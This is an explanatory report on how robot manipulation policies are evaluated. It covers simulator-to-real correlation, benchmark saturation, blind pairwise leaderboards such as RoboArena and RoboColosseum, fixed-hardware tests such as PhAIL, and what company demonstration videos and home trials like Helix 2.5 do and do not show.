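These correlations rest on very few policies. By the usual approximation, an r of 0.9 measured on five policies has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.99. RoboLab's identical ranking covers only four policies, which can be ordered in 24 ways, so a simulator that ranked them at random would get the order right about 4% of the time. RoboLab's lower r is less of a concern than it looks, because RoboArena rates policies on a scale similar to chess ratings, which shouldn't be expected to rise in a straight line with success rates.

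The choice of policies also matters. Three of the six policies in SIMPLER's main comparison were the same model at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through, and at the end. Almost any reasonable test would rank those three correctly, but developers usually have to choose between policies much closer in strength.

SIMPLER scored much lower in an independent comparison. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports tests of five recent VLAs on nine tasks, in three simulators and on a real robot arm, with changes to the lighting, layout, instruction wording or objects. SIMPLER's average r was 0.40, while two newer simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM, reached 0.73 and 0.79. The r values varied widely with the kind of change. VLA-Arena's was 0.99 when the wording changed and 0.24 when the visual conditions did. Some of this variation is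 noise in the real results, because each VLA had only about 45 real trials for each kind of change (five per task), which leaves a margin of error in its success rate of up to 15 percentage points either way.

The gap can also differ between policies, in which case no single correction can remove it. *AutoEval* (2025), the paper on the automated test station, reports that a policy called Open-π₀ often succeeded at putting a toy eggplant in a sink with the real robot but did very poorly in SIMPLER's simulation of the task.

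X2Real's figure measures something different from the others. X Square Robot compared one policy's results across eight tasks, so its r shows whether tasks that are hard in reality are also hard in simulation, not whether the simulator ranks policies correctly. The same problem can arise whenever researchers pool several tasks. For example, two policies might have real success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 on an easy task and 0.2 and 0.1 on a hard one. If their simulated rates are 0.8 and 0.9 on the easy task and 0.1 and 0.2 on the hard one, the pooled r is 0.96, even though the simulator ranks the policies in the wrong order on both tasks. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, pools 16 combinations of method and task because four methods per task give unstable rankings. It also reports MMRV within each task, which would reveal this error.

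X Square Robot's results show where simulation fails. On five ordinary tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket, the correlation (r) between simulated and real success rates was 0.96. Adding three tasks that needed precision lowered it to 0.74. In one of these, the robot put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials and none of the simulated ones. When the simulated robot fumbled, the legs of the glasses sometimes folded, and the policy could not recover. Similar success rates can also hide differences in behavior. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones. In reality it picked up the spoon on the first try, but in one simulated trial it needed about ten attempts, and it fumbled similarly in nearly every other simulated trial.

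It is less clear whether images or physics cause most of the gap. Jain and colleagues tried to separate the two by mixing real and simulated parts in the same trial. Performance did not fall when a real arm copied the simulated arm's movements and the policy saw real images. It fell by about 25% when the simulated arm copied the real one and the policy saw simulated images. Jain and colleagues conclude that images are the main problem. But the arm touched real objects in the first arrangement and simulated ones in the second, so some of the fall may come from simulated contact. The tasks were also simple ones with rigid objects, where errors in simulated friction matter less than they would for inserting a plug.

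### Testing inside a video model

A learned video model removes the need to write down the physics. It is a neural network trained on recordings to predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's action. A policy can then act inside the predicted video. In principle, such a model could learn how cloth folds from enough recordings of cloth.

Jain and colleagues tried this with an openly available model called Ctrl-World and had people score the resulting videos. The videos were hard to score because the model often invented things when the robot touched an object. Its MMRV was 0.22, meaning that the largest real performance gap between a policy and any other it was ranked against in the wrong order averaged 22 points. Other groups, including Google DeepMind's robotics team, had reported promising results in narrower settings. The Ctrl-World result dates from December 2025,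 and video models have been improving quickly, so it is a poor guide to what the best ones can do now. A monitor would still need to check any such model against real trials, as with any other simulator.

### Saturation and tuning to the simulator

A benchmark is saturated when the leading policies all score near the maximum, so it can no longer be used to distinguish between them or measure further progress. LIBERO, one of the most widely used simulated benchmarks for manipulation, is saturated. Jain and colleagues trained their policies on LIBERO's largest set of demonstrations and ran 4,500 trials of each policy. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, but the same policies' performance on real robots ranged from poor to good.

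According to Yang and colleagues, developers train on LIBERO demonstrations from scenes almost identical to the test scenes, which explains the high scores. A policy can do well by learning that particular virtual world, including its quirks, so a high score is weak evidence that it could cope with a different kitchen.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* contrasts high scores on RLBench, an older set of mostly short simulated tasks, with results on BEHAVIOR-1K, where robots failed about 88% of the household tasks. Both benchmarks are simulated, so the contrast shows how much a score depends on the tasks, not how simulation differs from reality. The BEHAVIOR-1K tasks are long and involve moving around a home.

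The 88% figure is for systems from 2025. Later results on other demanding simulators are also low, though they can't be combined with that figure to show a trend. The best policy in RoboLab's published results completed 28% of its attempts. X Square Robot's best policy completed 34% of its attempts at X2Real's tabletop tasks under unfamiliar conditions, but only 6 of 120 attempts at tasks where the robot also had to drive somewhere.

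X2Real also shows how much of a score comes from familiarity with the training scene. The policies learn from demonstrations recorded in one green-walled virtual booth, and X Square Robot tests them there and in varied scenes. Outside the booth, the best policy's score fell from 54% to 34% on the tabletop tasks, and from 90% to zero on one of them, putting a cup on a plate. On the driving tasks it fell from 58% to 5%, although only the background and the look of the tables had changed. In RoboLab, by contrast, π₀.₅, which had learned from varied real scenes and no simulated data, still succeeded in at least 85% of trials at two simple tasks when the background or tabletop changed. The robots and tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that training in one virtual setting makes a policy depend on that setting.

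Some training in the simulator makes its results agree better with real ones, but too much weakens that agreement. In PolaRiS, agreement improved after a few hundred training steps and got worse again when training went on too long. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, agreement was best with ten simulated demonstrations per task. With twenty, the simulator was worse than with no extra training at showing which changes would hurt a policy's real performance.

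Developers increasingly train on simulated data, which makes simulated tests harder to use for tracking progress over several years. A new policy trained on more of this data may score higher than last year's without being any better on a real robot. Giving every policy the same small amount of simulator training helps, but differences in the developers' earlier training can still affect the scores.

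Hidden tests address a cruder form of tuning, in which developers adjust a policy to the published scenes. Chen and colleagues publish RoboDojo's main test layouts but also check each submission on secret ones. Developers must also release the trained policy and its code to be listed as a verified entry. This makes cheating difficult but probably keeps out companies that want to keep their best models private.

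### Correcting simulated scores with real trials

A monitor can estimate a policy's absolute success rate in the real world by repeating some of the simulated trials on a real robot. X Square Robot cites a method called SureSim, which combines many simulated trials with a few matched real ones to produce this estimate and a confidence interval. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of 2,000 simulated layouts. The evaluator rebuilds 50 of those layouts in the laboratory, where the policy succeeds in 23 (46%), compared with 29 (58%) for the same 50 in simulation. The simulated rate was 12 points too high on these layouts, so subtracting 12 points from the original 60% gives a corrected estimate of 48%.

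How much this correction helps depends on how often simulated and real trials agree on the same layout. If they disagree on 10 of the 50 layouts, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The margin from the 50 real trials alone would be about 14 points, so the 2,000 simulated trials add little precision. If they disagree on only 6 layouts, the smallest number that fits these results, the margin falls to about 9 points. Simulated results can correlate strongly with real ones across policies and still be wrong for many individual layouts, and papers seldom report agreement by layout. The real trials also have to be repeated for each new generation of policies, because the size of the correction may have changed.

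## Comparing robots with different bodies in different places

A robot's score depends on its policy, body, camera layout and site. If one laboratory reports 70% for its policy on its own arm and another reports 50% for a different policy on a different arm, the gap may come from the policies, the grippers, the cameras or the lighting. Running more trials makes both figures more precise but doesn't separate these causes. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, point out that researchers routinely treat a benchmark score as evidence of general manipulation skill, although it measures success in one fixed set-up.

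Two laboratories could rank the same robot policies differently just because they placed a camera differently. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four policies on an arm that moves items from one bin to another. When the outside camera stood on the same side of the workspace as the destination bin, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 had a completion rate of 57.8% and π₀.₅ had 51.1%. When the camera stood on the opposite side, the source bin partly blocked its view of the destination, and the rates fell to 35.6% for GR00T and 45.0% for π₀.₅. Each figure comes from roughly 60 to 70 runs, so the lead in either layout is uncertain, but GR00T's 22-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

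Changing a robot's body changes the form of the output its policy must produce. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a low-cost arm called the SO-101 that takes six numbers per action (five joint positions and one for the gripper), a Franka research arm that takes eight, and a pair of YAM arms that takes 14. A network that outputs six numbers must be changed before it can control a robot that needs 14, so developers usually train a separate version for each body, on demonstrations from that body. A difference in score between two bodies may therefore come from the demonstrations as well as the hardware.

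Evaluators have two main ways to handle differences in robot bodies and locations. They can give everyone the same objects and tasks, or they can let tasks and places vary and compare policies only in pairs, running both on the same robot in the same place.

### Standard kits and fixed tasks

Roboticists have used shared sets of test objects for years. The Yale-CMU-Berkeley (YCB) set pairs household items with digital models of them, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed boards for testing assembly skills. Two laboratories with the same set can attempt the same task, but nobody checks whether both followed the instructions or reported all their failures. Competitions solve this problem by having the same judges watch every team. But they are expensive to attend, and nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions afterwards.

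*ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026) combines shipped kits with central judging. A team receives the objects, sets up its own robot and starts a program that immediately registers the attempt on a central server, so the team cannot quietly discard a failure. Each team gets a limited number of attempts in a given period. The server sends a random code, which the team holds up to a separate camera to prove that the video is new. At random moments during the run, the server requests a hash of the current video frame. This short fingerprint would no longer match the frame if anyone edited it later. Human judges then score every video by the same rules.

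The tasks form two tracks. The Physical Skills Track tests how well a robot controls contact with objects. In one task, the robot inserts steel pegs of five shapes into a transparent board, with clearances of 3, 1, 0.1 and 0.02 millimetres. In others, it threads a cable around clips, following a layout that the server sends during the test, or clears a table of objects that may be scattered, close together or stacked. The Embodied Reasoning Track uses physically easy tasks, such as arranging coloured blocks to match a picture or a written instruction, so a robot that fails one has probably misunderstood the goal.

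ManipulationNet uses the same objects, instructions and judging for every team, but lets each team choose its robot. A score therefore measures the complete system, and a team could raise it by buying a more precise arm. This is a serious drawback for researchers comparing learning methods. It matters less to someone tracking whether any robot can insert a peg with 0.02 millimetres of clearance, who can repeat the test with the same kit in five years. Because the test covers a range of clearances, it can also show progress before robots solve the hardest version. The first published results are preliminary and come from methods built for one task each, so they do not measure the performance of general-purpose policies.

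PhAIL (Physical AI Leaderboard) also holds the robot constant. Every policy uses the same Franka arm and gripper to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between bins. Arkhangelskiy's company, Positronic Robotics, fine-tuned all four policies on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours of robot operation. A scheduler picks the next policy at random and hides its identity from the operator.

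Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported at the launch in March that PhAIL replaces success rates with two measures that companies already use to assess automation: units (items moved) per hour, and mean time between failures or assists. PhAIL's launch post, *Introducing PhAIL*, describes the second as how long the robot runs before a person has to step in. A warehouse manager can use both figures directly, but they depend on the time limit for each item. PhAIL's calculation adds the full limit for every lost item, so raising the limit from 30 to 240 seconds lowers the units per hour and lengthens the time between failures for the same recorded runs.

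To make the results less dependent on the hardware, PhAIL also measures a person controlling the same arm remotely. The person averaged 10.5 seconds per item, while the two best policies, π₀.₅ and GR00T, averaged about 77 seconds, counting each lost item as 240 seconds. For each kind of object, PhAIL divides the person's time by the policy's, then averages these ratios, which gives π₀.₅ 13.8% of human speed and GR00T 13.3%. A slow gripper slows both the person and the policy, so the ratio removes part of the hardware's effect. The ratio can also mislead, because a robot that is awkward to control remotely would slow the person down and make its policy look better.

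Even with so much held constant, the winner depends on the measure. GR00T moved the most items within 30 seconds each, π₀.₅ had the highest average speed relative to the person, and an older design called ACT was the most likely to beat the person's time on an item. ACT was often quick when it succeeded but lost more items. The gap between π₀.₅ and GR00T was too small for any of Arkhangelskiy's tests to detect. PhAIL also trades breadth for precision. It covers one arm and one kind of work, so a policy that tops its leaderboard may be poor at folding shirts.

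### Blind comparisons at many sites

A general-purpose policy is supposed to handle many tasks and places, and no single fixed task can test that. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets evaluators choose their own tasks and scenes. When an evaluator at one of seven universities requests a test, a central server assigns two policies at random without revealing which they are. The evaluator arranges a scene, types an instruction and runs the first policy, then restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the second. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, states which was better and explains why.

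The Bradley-Terry model turns these separate contests into one ranking. It gives each policy a strength, θ, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded results most probable. Many leaderboards then multiply these strengths by 400/ln 10 to put them on the scale used for chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. The model can predict contests that never took place. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C about 76% of the time.

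The basic model assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions. But when a task is far too hard for both policies, the evaluator's preference may be close to random. Atreya and colleagues therefore use the preferences alone to sort the comparisons statistically into groups of differing difficulty. They also allow for a policy being unusually good or bad at a particular group.

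To test the method, evaluators made 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. After each comparison, they also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 612 × 7 = 4,284 rollouts. They then ranked the policies by average progress score across all these rollouts and used this ranking as a reference. Rankings from the pairwise preferences correlated with the reference much better than rankings from a conventional test, in which each policy made 44 attempts at a fixed set of 17 tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough to match the reference well.

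This result probably overstates the advantage of pairwise testing. The reference ranking used the same tasks as the pairwise comparisons, and two of every seven of its rollouts came from those comparisons, while the fixed test used different tasks. The underlying argument is still sound, because 17 tasks are a small sample of what a general-purpose policy may have to do.

Unlike a fixed test, RoboArena doesn't let researchers easily change one condition at a time, such as the camera angle, and its ratings don't measure how often a policy finishes a task. Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but preferred the one that moved more quickly or confidently. All the robots in the original study were Franka arms in the same configuration, so the ranking did not cover other robot bodies.

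Atreya and colleagues warned in 2025 that they had not studied evaluators who try to distort the results. In June 2026, Pertsch announced in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the maintainers had found some evidence of manipulation, partly through reports from other roboticists, and had taken steps to protect the leaderboard. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams volunteered as evaluators but often left assigned evaluations unfinished. The leaderboard now marks policies with few results.

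Unfinished evaluations distort a policy's rating most when they are mostly defeats. Suppose a policy wins 20 of 40 comparisons, but half of its 20 defeats are never recorded. Its recorded win rate rises from 50% to 67%, adding about 120 rating points. Hiding the policies' names may not prevent this, because teams can host their own policies and could notice when their server is in use. However, remote hosting lets a company enter a policy without handing over its weights.

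Chatbot Arena, the language-model leaderboard that inspired RoboArena, has had related problems. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how private testing and the unannounced removal of models have distorted its rankings. Private testing lets a company publish only its luckiest score.

### RoboColosseum's Open Track

RoboColosseum, published in November 2026, extends pairwise testing to more bodies and replaces volunteers with up to 30 full-time operators. The operators tested eight systems between 17 September and 28 October 2026. Five are VLAs: GR00T N1.7, π₀.₅, MolmoAct2, G0.5 and LingBot-VLA v2. The other three are the frontier language models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The study uses four bodies: the SO-101, the Franka, the pair of YAM arms and the Unitree G1 humanoid.

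Its Open Track follows RoboArena's approach. Operators made 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories, with a new task each time. None of the policies received training on the particular task. To rank them, Nguyen and colleagues use a Rasch model, which statisticians developed for school and intelligence tests. It gives each policy an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, β, and assumes that

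P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A policy whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Unlike a record of wins and losses, this model distinguishes a tie in which both policies succeed, which suggests an easy task, from a tie in which both fail. But each task appears in only one comparison, which gives two outcomes, far too few to measure its difficulty. The model therefore also uses the operator's rating of the task from 1 to 10. It assumes that higher-rated tasks are harder on average and estimates how much harder from all the results.

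The published rating is R = 1500 + (400/ln 10) × θ. A 100-point lead multiplies the odds of success by 10^(100/400), or about 1.78. If one policy succeeds at a task 20% of the time (odds of 0.25), a policy rated 100 points higher has odds of 0.44 and succeeds about 31% of the time. The same lead raises a 50% success rate to 64%, but a 2% rate only to 3.5%. On hard tasks, a policy can therefore have a much higher rating than another and still be of little practical use.

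The systems succeeded in 30.7% of attempts at tasks that operators rated 1 to 4 for difficulty, and in 0.4% of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10. Average progress fell from 56.6% to 3.5%, so on the hardest tasks the robots usually failed near the beginning. The true decline may be less steep, because operators recorded the difficulty rating along with the results, and watching two robots fail could make a task seem harder. The mix of robots and tasks also varied with the rating.

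Nguyen and colleagues also sorted the tasks into six categories, such as opening and closing, handling soft objects and using tools. No system succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any category. MolmoAct2 had the best relative score among the VLAs in all six, but succeeded in only 6% to 13% of its attempts. Several people who worked on RoboColosseum also helped build MolmoAct2, and for two of the three arm-based robots, the Open Track versions of the policies were trained on MolmoAct2 datasets. Blind testing keeps operators from favouring MolmoAct2, but it doesn't remove any advantage from training on data collected for that model.

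The frontier language models did surprisingly well for systems not built to control robots. They received camera images and joint positions and chose the next target joint positions, up to 30 times per trial. In 901 comparisons with a VLA on the same task, the language model made more progress in 394, the VLA in 265, and they tied in 242. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 12.1 and 11.0 percentage points more progress than the VLA, while Grok 4.7 averaged 7.5 points less. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rating on the SO-101 and YAM arms, and GPT-6 Astra on the Franka.

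The ratings depend more on the choice of sites for some robots than for others. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two random halves and ranked the systems separately in each. For the Franka and YAM arms, the two rankings put about 85% of pairs of systems in the same order. For the SO-101, they matched on only 59% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random rankings, so this ranking is weak evidence about which system is better.

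Fewer comparisons are needed when testing concentrates on pairs of systems whose order is still uncertain. With this method, it took between 400 and 500 comparisons to put 90% of pairs in the same order as the full dataset did, compared with about 1,000 when pairs were chosen at random. Reaching 95% agreement with random subsets took about 4,755 comparisons, or 83% of all the data, and one or two of the 28 pairs formed by the eight systems were still typically in a different order. Nguyen and colleagues compare the subsets with the same dataset they were drawn from, so agreement with a completely new round of testing would probably be lower.

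### RoboColosseum after fine-tuning

The Fine-tune Track measures how well the five VLAs learn particular tasks, with five tasks for each robot body. For each task, operators recorded 100 demonstrations on the same robot and in the same place later used for the test. Every policy learned from the same demonstrations and then had 25 trials, except in two cases, which operators stopped early for safety.

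Success rates were much higher than in the Open Track but varied greatly between tasks. On the Franka, π₀.₅ put a mug on a coaster in all 25 trials, MolmoAct2 in 56%, LingBot-VLA v2 in 48%, GR00T in 12% and G0.5 in none. On the same arm, LingBot-VLA v2 always opened a drawer but never put a marker in a holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but put the marker in its holder 88% of the time, so no single measure of task difficulty can explain both results. A single rating for each policy hides such differences, and five tasks are too few to average them out.

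The humanoid completed none of its five tasks with any policy. The tasks were putting a plate in a rack, carrying a box to a table, folding a towel, loading a washing machine and hanging up keys. Each policy failed all 125 of its trials, but could still have a true average success rate of up to about 3% on these tasks. Average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%, but most of this was not progress in manipulation. The first scoring criterion is to walk forward in four of the tasks and to squat in the fifth. A robot that met only the first criterion in every trial would score 18.2%. The humanoid met at most one criterion in more than 60% of trials.

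The table gives each policy's average progress score on each body as a percentage, with its rank in brackets.

| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | Two YAM arms | G1 humanoid | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 89.0 (1) | 56.4 (4) | 52.6 (4) | 22.7 (2) | 11 |
| π₀.₅ | 85.4 (2) | 91.2 (1) | 97.2 (1) | 16.3 (4) | 8 |
| MolmoAct2 | 71.8 (3) | 78.2 (2) | 72.1 (3) | 19.8 (3) | 11 |
| G0.5 | 58.8 (4) | 44.8 (5) | 89.1 (2) | 13.3 (5) | 16 |
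| LingBot-VLA v2 | 55.2 (5) | 59.4 (3) | 48.3 (5) | 23.2 (1) | 14 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude from these ranks that agreement between bodies is weak. They measure it with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every body produces the same ranking and 0 if all the policies have the same sum of ranks. With m bodies and n policies,

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)],

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each policy's sum of ranks and the average sum. The average here is 12, so the differences are −1, −4, −1, 4 and 2, and S is 38. With four bodies and five policies, W is 12 × 38 / (16 × 120), or about 0.24.

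Random rankings would give an average W of 1/m for m bodies, or 0.25 for four. The observed agreement is almost exactly what chance would produce, and W would have to reach about 0.55 to be significant at the 5% level. Four rankings of five policies are too few to detect a moderate relationship, so a policy's strength on one body could still be related to its strength on another. Without the humanoid, on which every policy failed, W rises to 0.51. Random rankings on three bodies would average 0.33, and the difference is still well within the range of chance.

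Even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of the body. The Franka tests took place in an office in Shenzhen, the SO-101 and YAM tests mostly on a university campus in Singapore, and the humanoid tests in Malaysian homes. Each body also had its own tasks. On the SO-101, where GR00T came first, Nguyen and colleagues trained all of the model except its vision and language network, while on the other robots they trained the whole model. To separate these causes, researchers would have to run the same tasks on several bodies at the same sites.

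The order of the VLAs also changed between the two tracks. On the Franka, π₀.₅ was last of the five in the Open Track and first after fine-tuning, while G0.5 fell from second to last. On the YAM arms, π₀.₅ rose from fourth to first. Across the three robots, the two tracks agreed on the order of only 13 of 30 pairs. The rank correlations between the tracks were −0.20 on the SO-101, −0.40 on the Franka and 0.20 on the YAM arms, but with only five policies, none of these correlations differs reliably from zero. The tracks also use different tasks, starting versions of the policies and scores. Still, a buyer who planned to fine-tune a policy for a particular job could not have relied on the Open Track to choose one.

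### Why a ranking can hide progress

A ranking of current policies doesn't show how fast robots are improving. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences in strength between policies, so adding the same amount to every strength leaves its predictions unchanged. If every policy on a leaderboard improved by the same amount, however large, the ratings would stay the same. The Rasch model has the same problem unless task difficulties are fixed, because raising every ability and every difficulty equally also leaves its predictions unchanged.

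RoboColosseum's human difficulty ratings could keep the scale fixed only if operators applied the same standard year after year. People who have become used to better robots may give a 4 to a task they would once have given an 8. Atreya and colleagues see it as a strength of RoboArena that evaluators can choose tasks to suit the abilities of the best policies. This keeps the contests informative, but if the tasks keep getting harder, the success rate could stay constant even while robots improve rapidly.

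One solution is to keep old policies in the pool so that ratings from different years share a zero point. Suppose the best policy of 2026 succeeds at a task 20% of the time, and in 2028 a new policy wins 90% of the comparisons in which exactly one of the two succeeds. Under the Rasch model, the new policy's odds of success are nine times as high, a lead of about 380 rating points, so it should succeed at the same task about 69% of the time.

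To remain usable, old policies need a working robot of the right type and software that still runs. They also stop being useful once they lose every comparison. If a new policy wins 50 decisive comparisons out of 50, its lead could plausibly be 500 points or 1,000. The organisers can avoid this by adding a newer reference policy before the old one falls too far behind, but errors then accumulate. If each link between two reference policies has a standard error of 40 points, a chain of four independent links has a standard error of 80.

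The alternative is an anchor task, which evaluators repeat unchanged for years. ManipulationNet's peg board would work well, and RoboColosseum's 20 fine-tuning tasks might too, since Nguyen and colleagues have published the demonstrations and scoring rules. PhAIL's human operator is another fixed reference point, as long as the remote-control equipment stays the same. With an anchor task, evaluators don't have to maintain old policies, but developers can train specifically for it, so the organisers would also need to keep some versions secret.

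π₀.₅, which dates from April 2025, has become something of an accidental reference policy. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* observes that it has stayed near the top of robot leaderboards for much longer than language models usually do. This could mean that progress has been slow. The essay also suggests that newer developers haven't yet collected as much robot data, and that benchmarks such as RoboArena may be too easy to reveal improvement. In RoboColosseum, newer VLAs had overtaken π₀.₅ on the Franka in the Open Track, but none beat it there after fine-tuning.

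## What demonstrations and commercial deployments reveal

Many of the strongest robot policies belong to companies that do not enter public benchmarks. Most evidence about these policies comes from the companies themselves, as videos, success rates and figures on deployed robots. This evidence covers abilities that no shared test measures, but each company decides what to film, count and publish.

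### What a video can hide

A video of one success shows that a robot can do the task, but not how often it succeeds. A robot that succeeds in 10% of its attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 filmed attempts.

The robot may also have had human help. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks to guests at a company event. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) concludes that people were almost certainly controlling them remotely. If so, the event was evidence about Tesla's hardware but not its software.

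Sped-up video and staging can also make robots look more capable than they are. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes demonstrations of bedroom tidying played at up to ten times normal speed. In a Berkeley demonstration of shelf assembly, a person drove all the screws, and the last plank had handles made for the robot. Another robot turned a key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that its developers had trained it on those particular locks.

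| What a viewer cannot tell | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| How many takes failed | A count of all attempts, with each one registered before it starts |
| Playback speed | Uncut footage with a clock in view |
| Whether a person was steering | Logs of all remote commands, or an outside observer |
| Whether the robot trained on these objects or in this room | Objects and rooms that an outsider picks after training ends |
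| Who prepared and reset the scene | Footage that includes the resets, with the human time they took |

A long uncut video removes some of these doubts. Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, released an hour-long video of one robot sorting packages on a conveyor belt. The robot handled over 95% of them correctly and recovered from its mistakes, but worked at about a quarter of the speed of an average employee.

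Shorter videos leave more questions unanswered. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a four-minute run in which a humanoid unloads and reloads a dishwasher without human intervention. That description rules out remote control, but the robot may have failed in other takes or practiced in the same kitchen. According to a Chinese technology report, 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), Helix 02, the policy in the video, learned from data collected where the robot would later work.

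### Epoch AI's review of 14 tasks

Rivière and Denain went beyond individual videos by asking the same questions about 14 concrete tasks in industry, homes and navigation. They defined each task precisely. To pass the cable task, for example, a robot must connect at least three types of cable inside a desktop computer's cramped case, and the computer must then start. For each task, they assessed the best robot of any shape on its reliability, speed relative to a person, cost, operating constraints, and ability to handle new places and objects. They then assigned the task to one of five levels.

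| Level | What it means | Tasks in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting PC cables; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have most of the required abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
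| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or scope | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value | Picking varied warehouse items; navigating underwater |

Robots do best where the surroundings are controlled or small errors do no harm. Rivière and Denain call transfer the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations use robots fine-tuned for one task in one setting. They consider speed less important because robots, though typically three to ten times slower than people, can work 20 hours a day. In industry, those longer hours cannot make up for a tenfold gap, since 20 hours is only two and a half ordinary shifts. Slowness matters less in homes, where nobody has to wait while the robot folds the laundry.

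The review is based on a careful reading of existing evidence, not new trials. Where companies publish no reliability figures, Rivière and Denain sometimes infer high reliability from long commercial use. This is reasonable for a submersible that nobody can reach during a dive, but riskier for robots when people can intervene in person or remotely. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but also that many unusual situations required teleoperation. The levels are also so coarse that a robot could double its success rate without moving up one.

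### Holson's household challenge

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a challenge of 15 everyday chores in five groups: doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet work. They ranged from opening a door with a round knob to peeling an orange by hand. He picked tasks that seemed to need what robots lacked, such as a sense of touch and control over force. Each entry had to be an uncut, normal-speed video of a robot acting on its own and taking no more than ten times as long as Holson had. The first robot to finish a task won, so one successful take was enough.

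Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or 18 months, except hanging up a dress shirt, which he expected to take three to ten years. Less than four months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported solutions to ten tasks, including using a key and washing a greasy pan. The company's robot also peeled an orange, but with a tool that the rules forbid. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* gives the total as 11, apparently counting the orange. The robot could not hang up the dress shirt because its gripper did not fit inside the sleeve.

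Physical Intelligence reported an average success rate of 52% and an average progress score of 72%. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in three attempts, so it can meet Holson's challenge and still fail almost half the time. Physical Intelligence did not state in the text of its announcement how many trials it averaged.

Each task also needed its own fine-tuning, usually on less than nine hours of data. The company recorded 176 successful demonstrations to teach the robot to turn a sock inside out. According to Understanding AI, the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. Holson told Scientific American that the robot might fail if the table, lighting or sock were different.

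A control experiment gives better evidence of what had improved. When Physical Intelligence fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model that had no broad training on robot data, the model never succeeded, and its average progress score was 9%. A company with a broadly trained robot policy could apparently add a difficult, narrow skill with about a day's worth of demonstrations.

Holson had assumed that spreading peanut butter and turning a key required force sensors. The robot had none, and may have judged force by watching its rubber fingers and the bread deform. Holson, who had estimated that home robots were at least 15 years away, now estimates at least six. Holson is a specialist and was trying to grade the tasks by difficulty, but still expected the harder ones to take several times longer than they did.

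Competitors have since improved on some of these results. In April 2026, the Chinese company Xingdong Era peeled an orange without tools and beat Physical Intelligence's times on the key and sock tasks, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). But Holson had published a harder set of tasks in January, including hammering a nail, catching an egg and taking out the trash. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them.

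### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure tested transfer more directly in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoids running a new policy, Helix 2.5, to make beds, fold towels and pick up toys. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports a 56% success rate, against 9% for a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary, gives the counts behind this result.

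| Task | Required for success | Helix 2.5 | Without the human-behaviour data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Both pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, duvet spread out | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Folding towels | All four folded and in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Picking up toys | All 13 to 15 in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All tasks | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

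Figure gives the last percentage as 9%, although 35 of 420 is 8.3%. Both policies had the same design and learned from the same demonstrations of the three tasks. The only difference was that Helix 2.5 had first trained on Index, Figure's large dataset of people doing physical activities.

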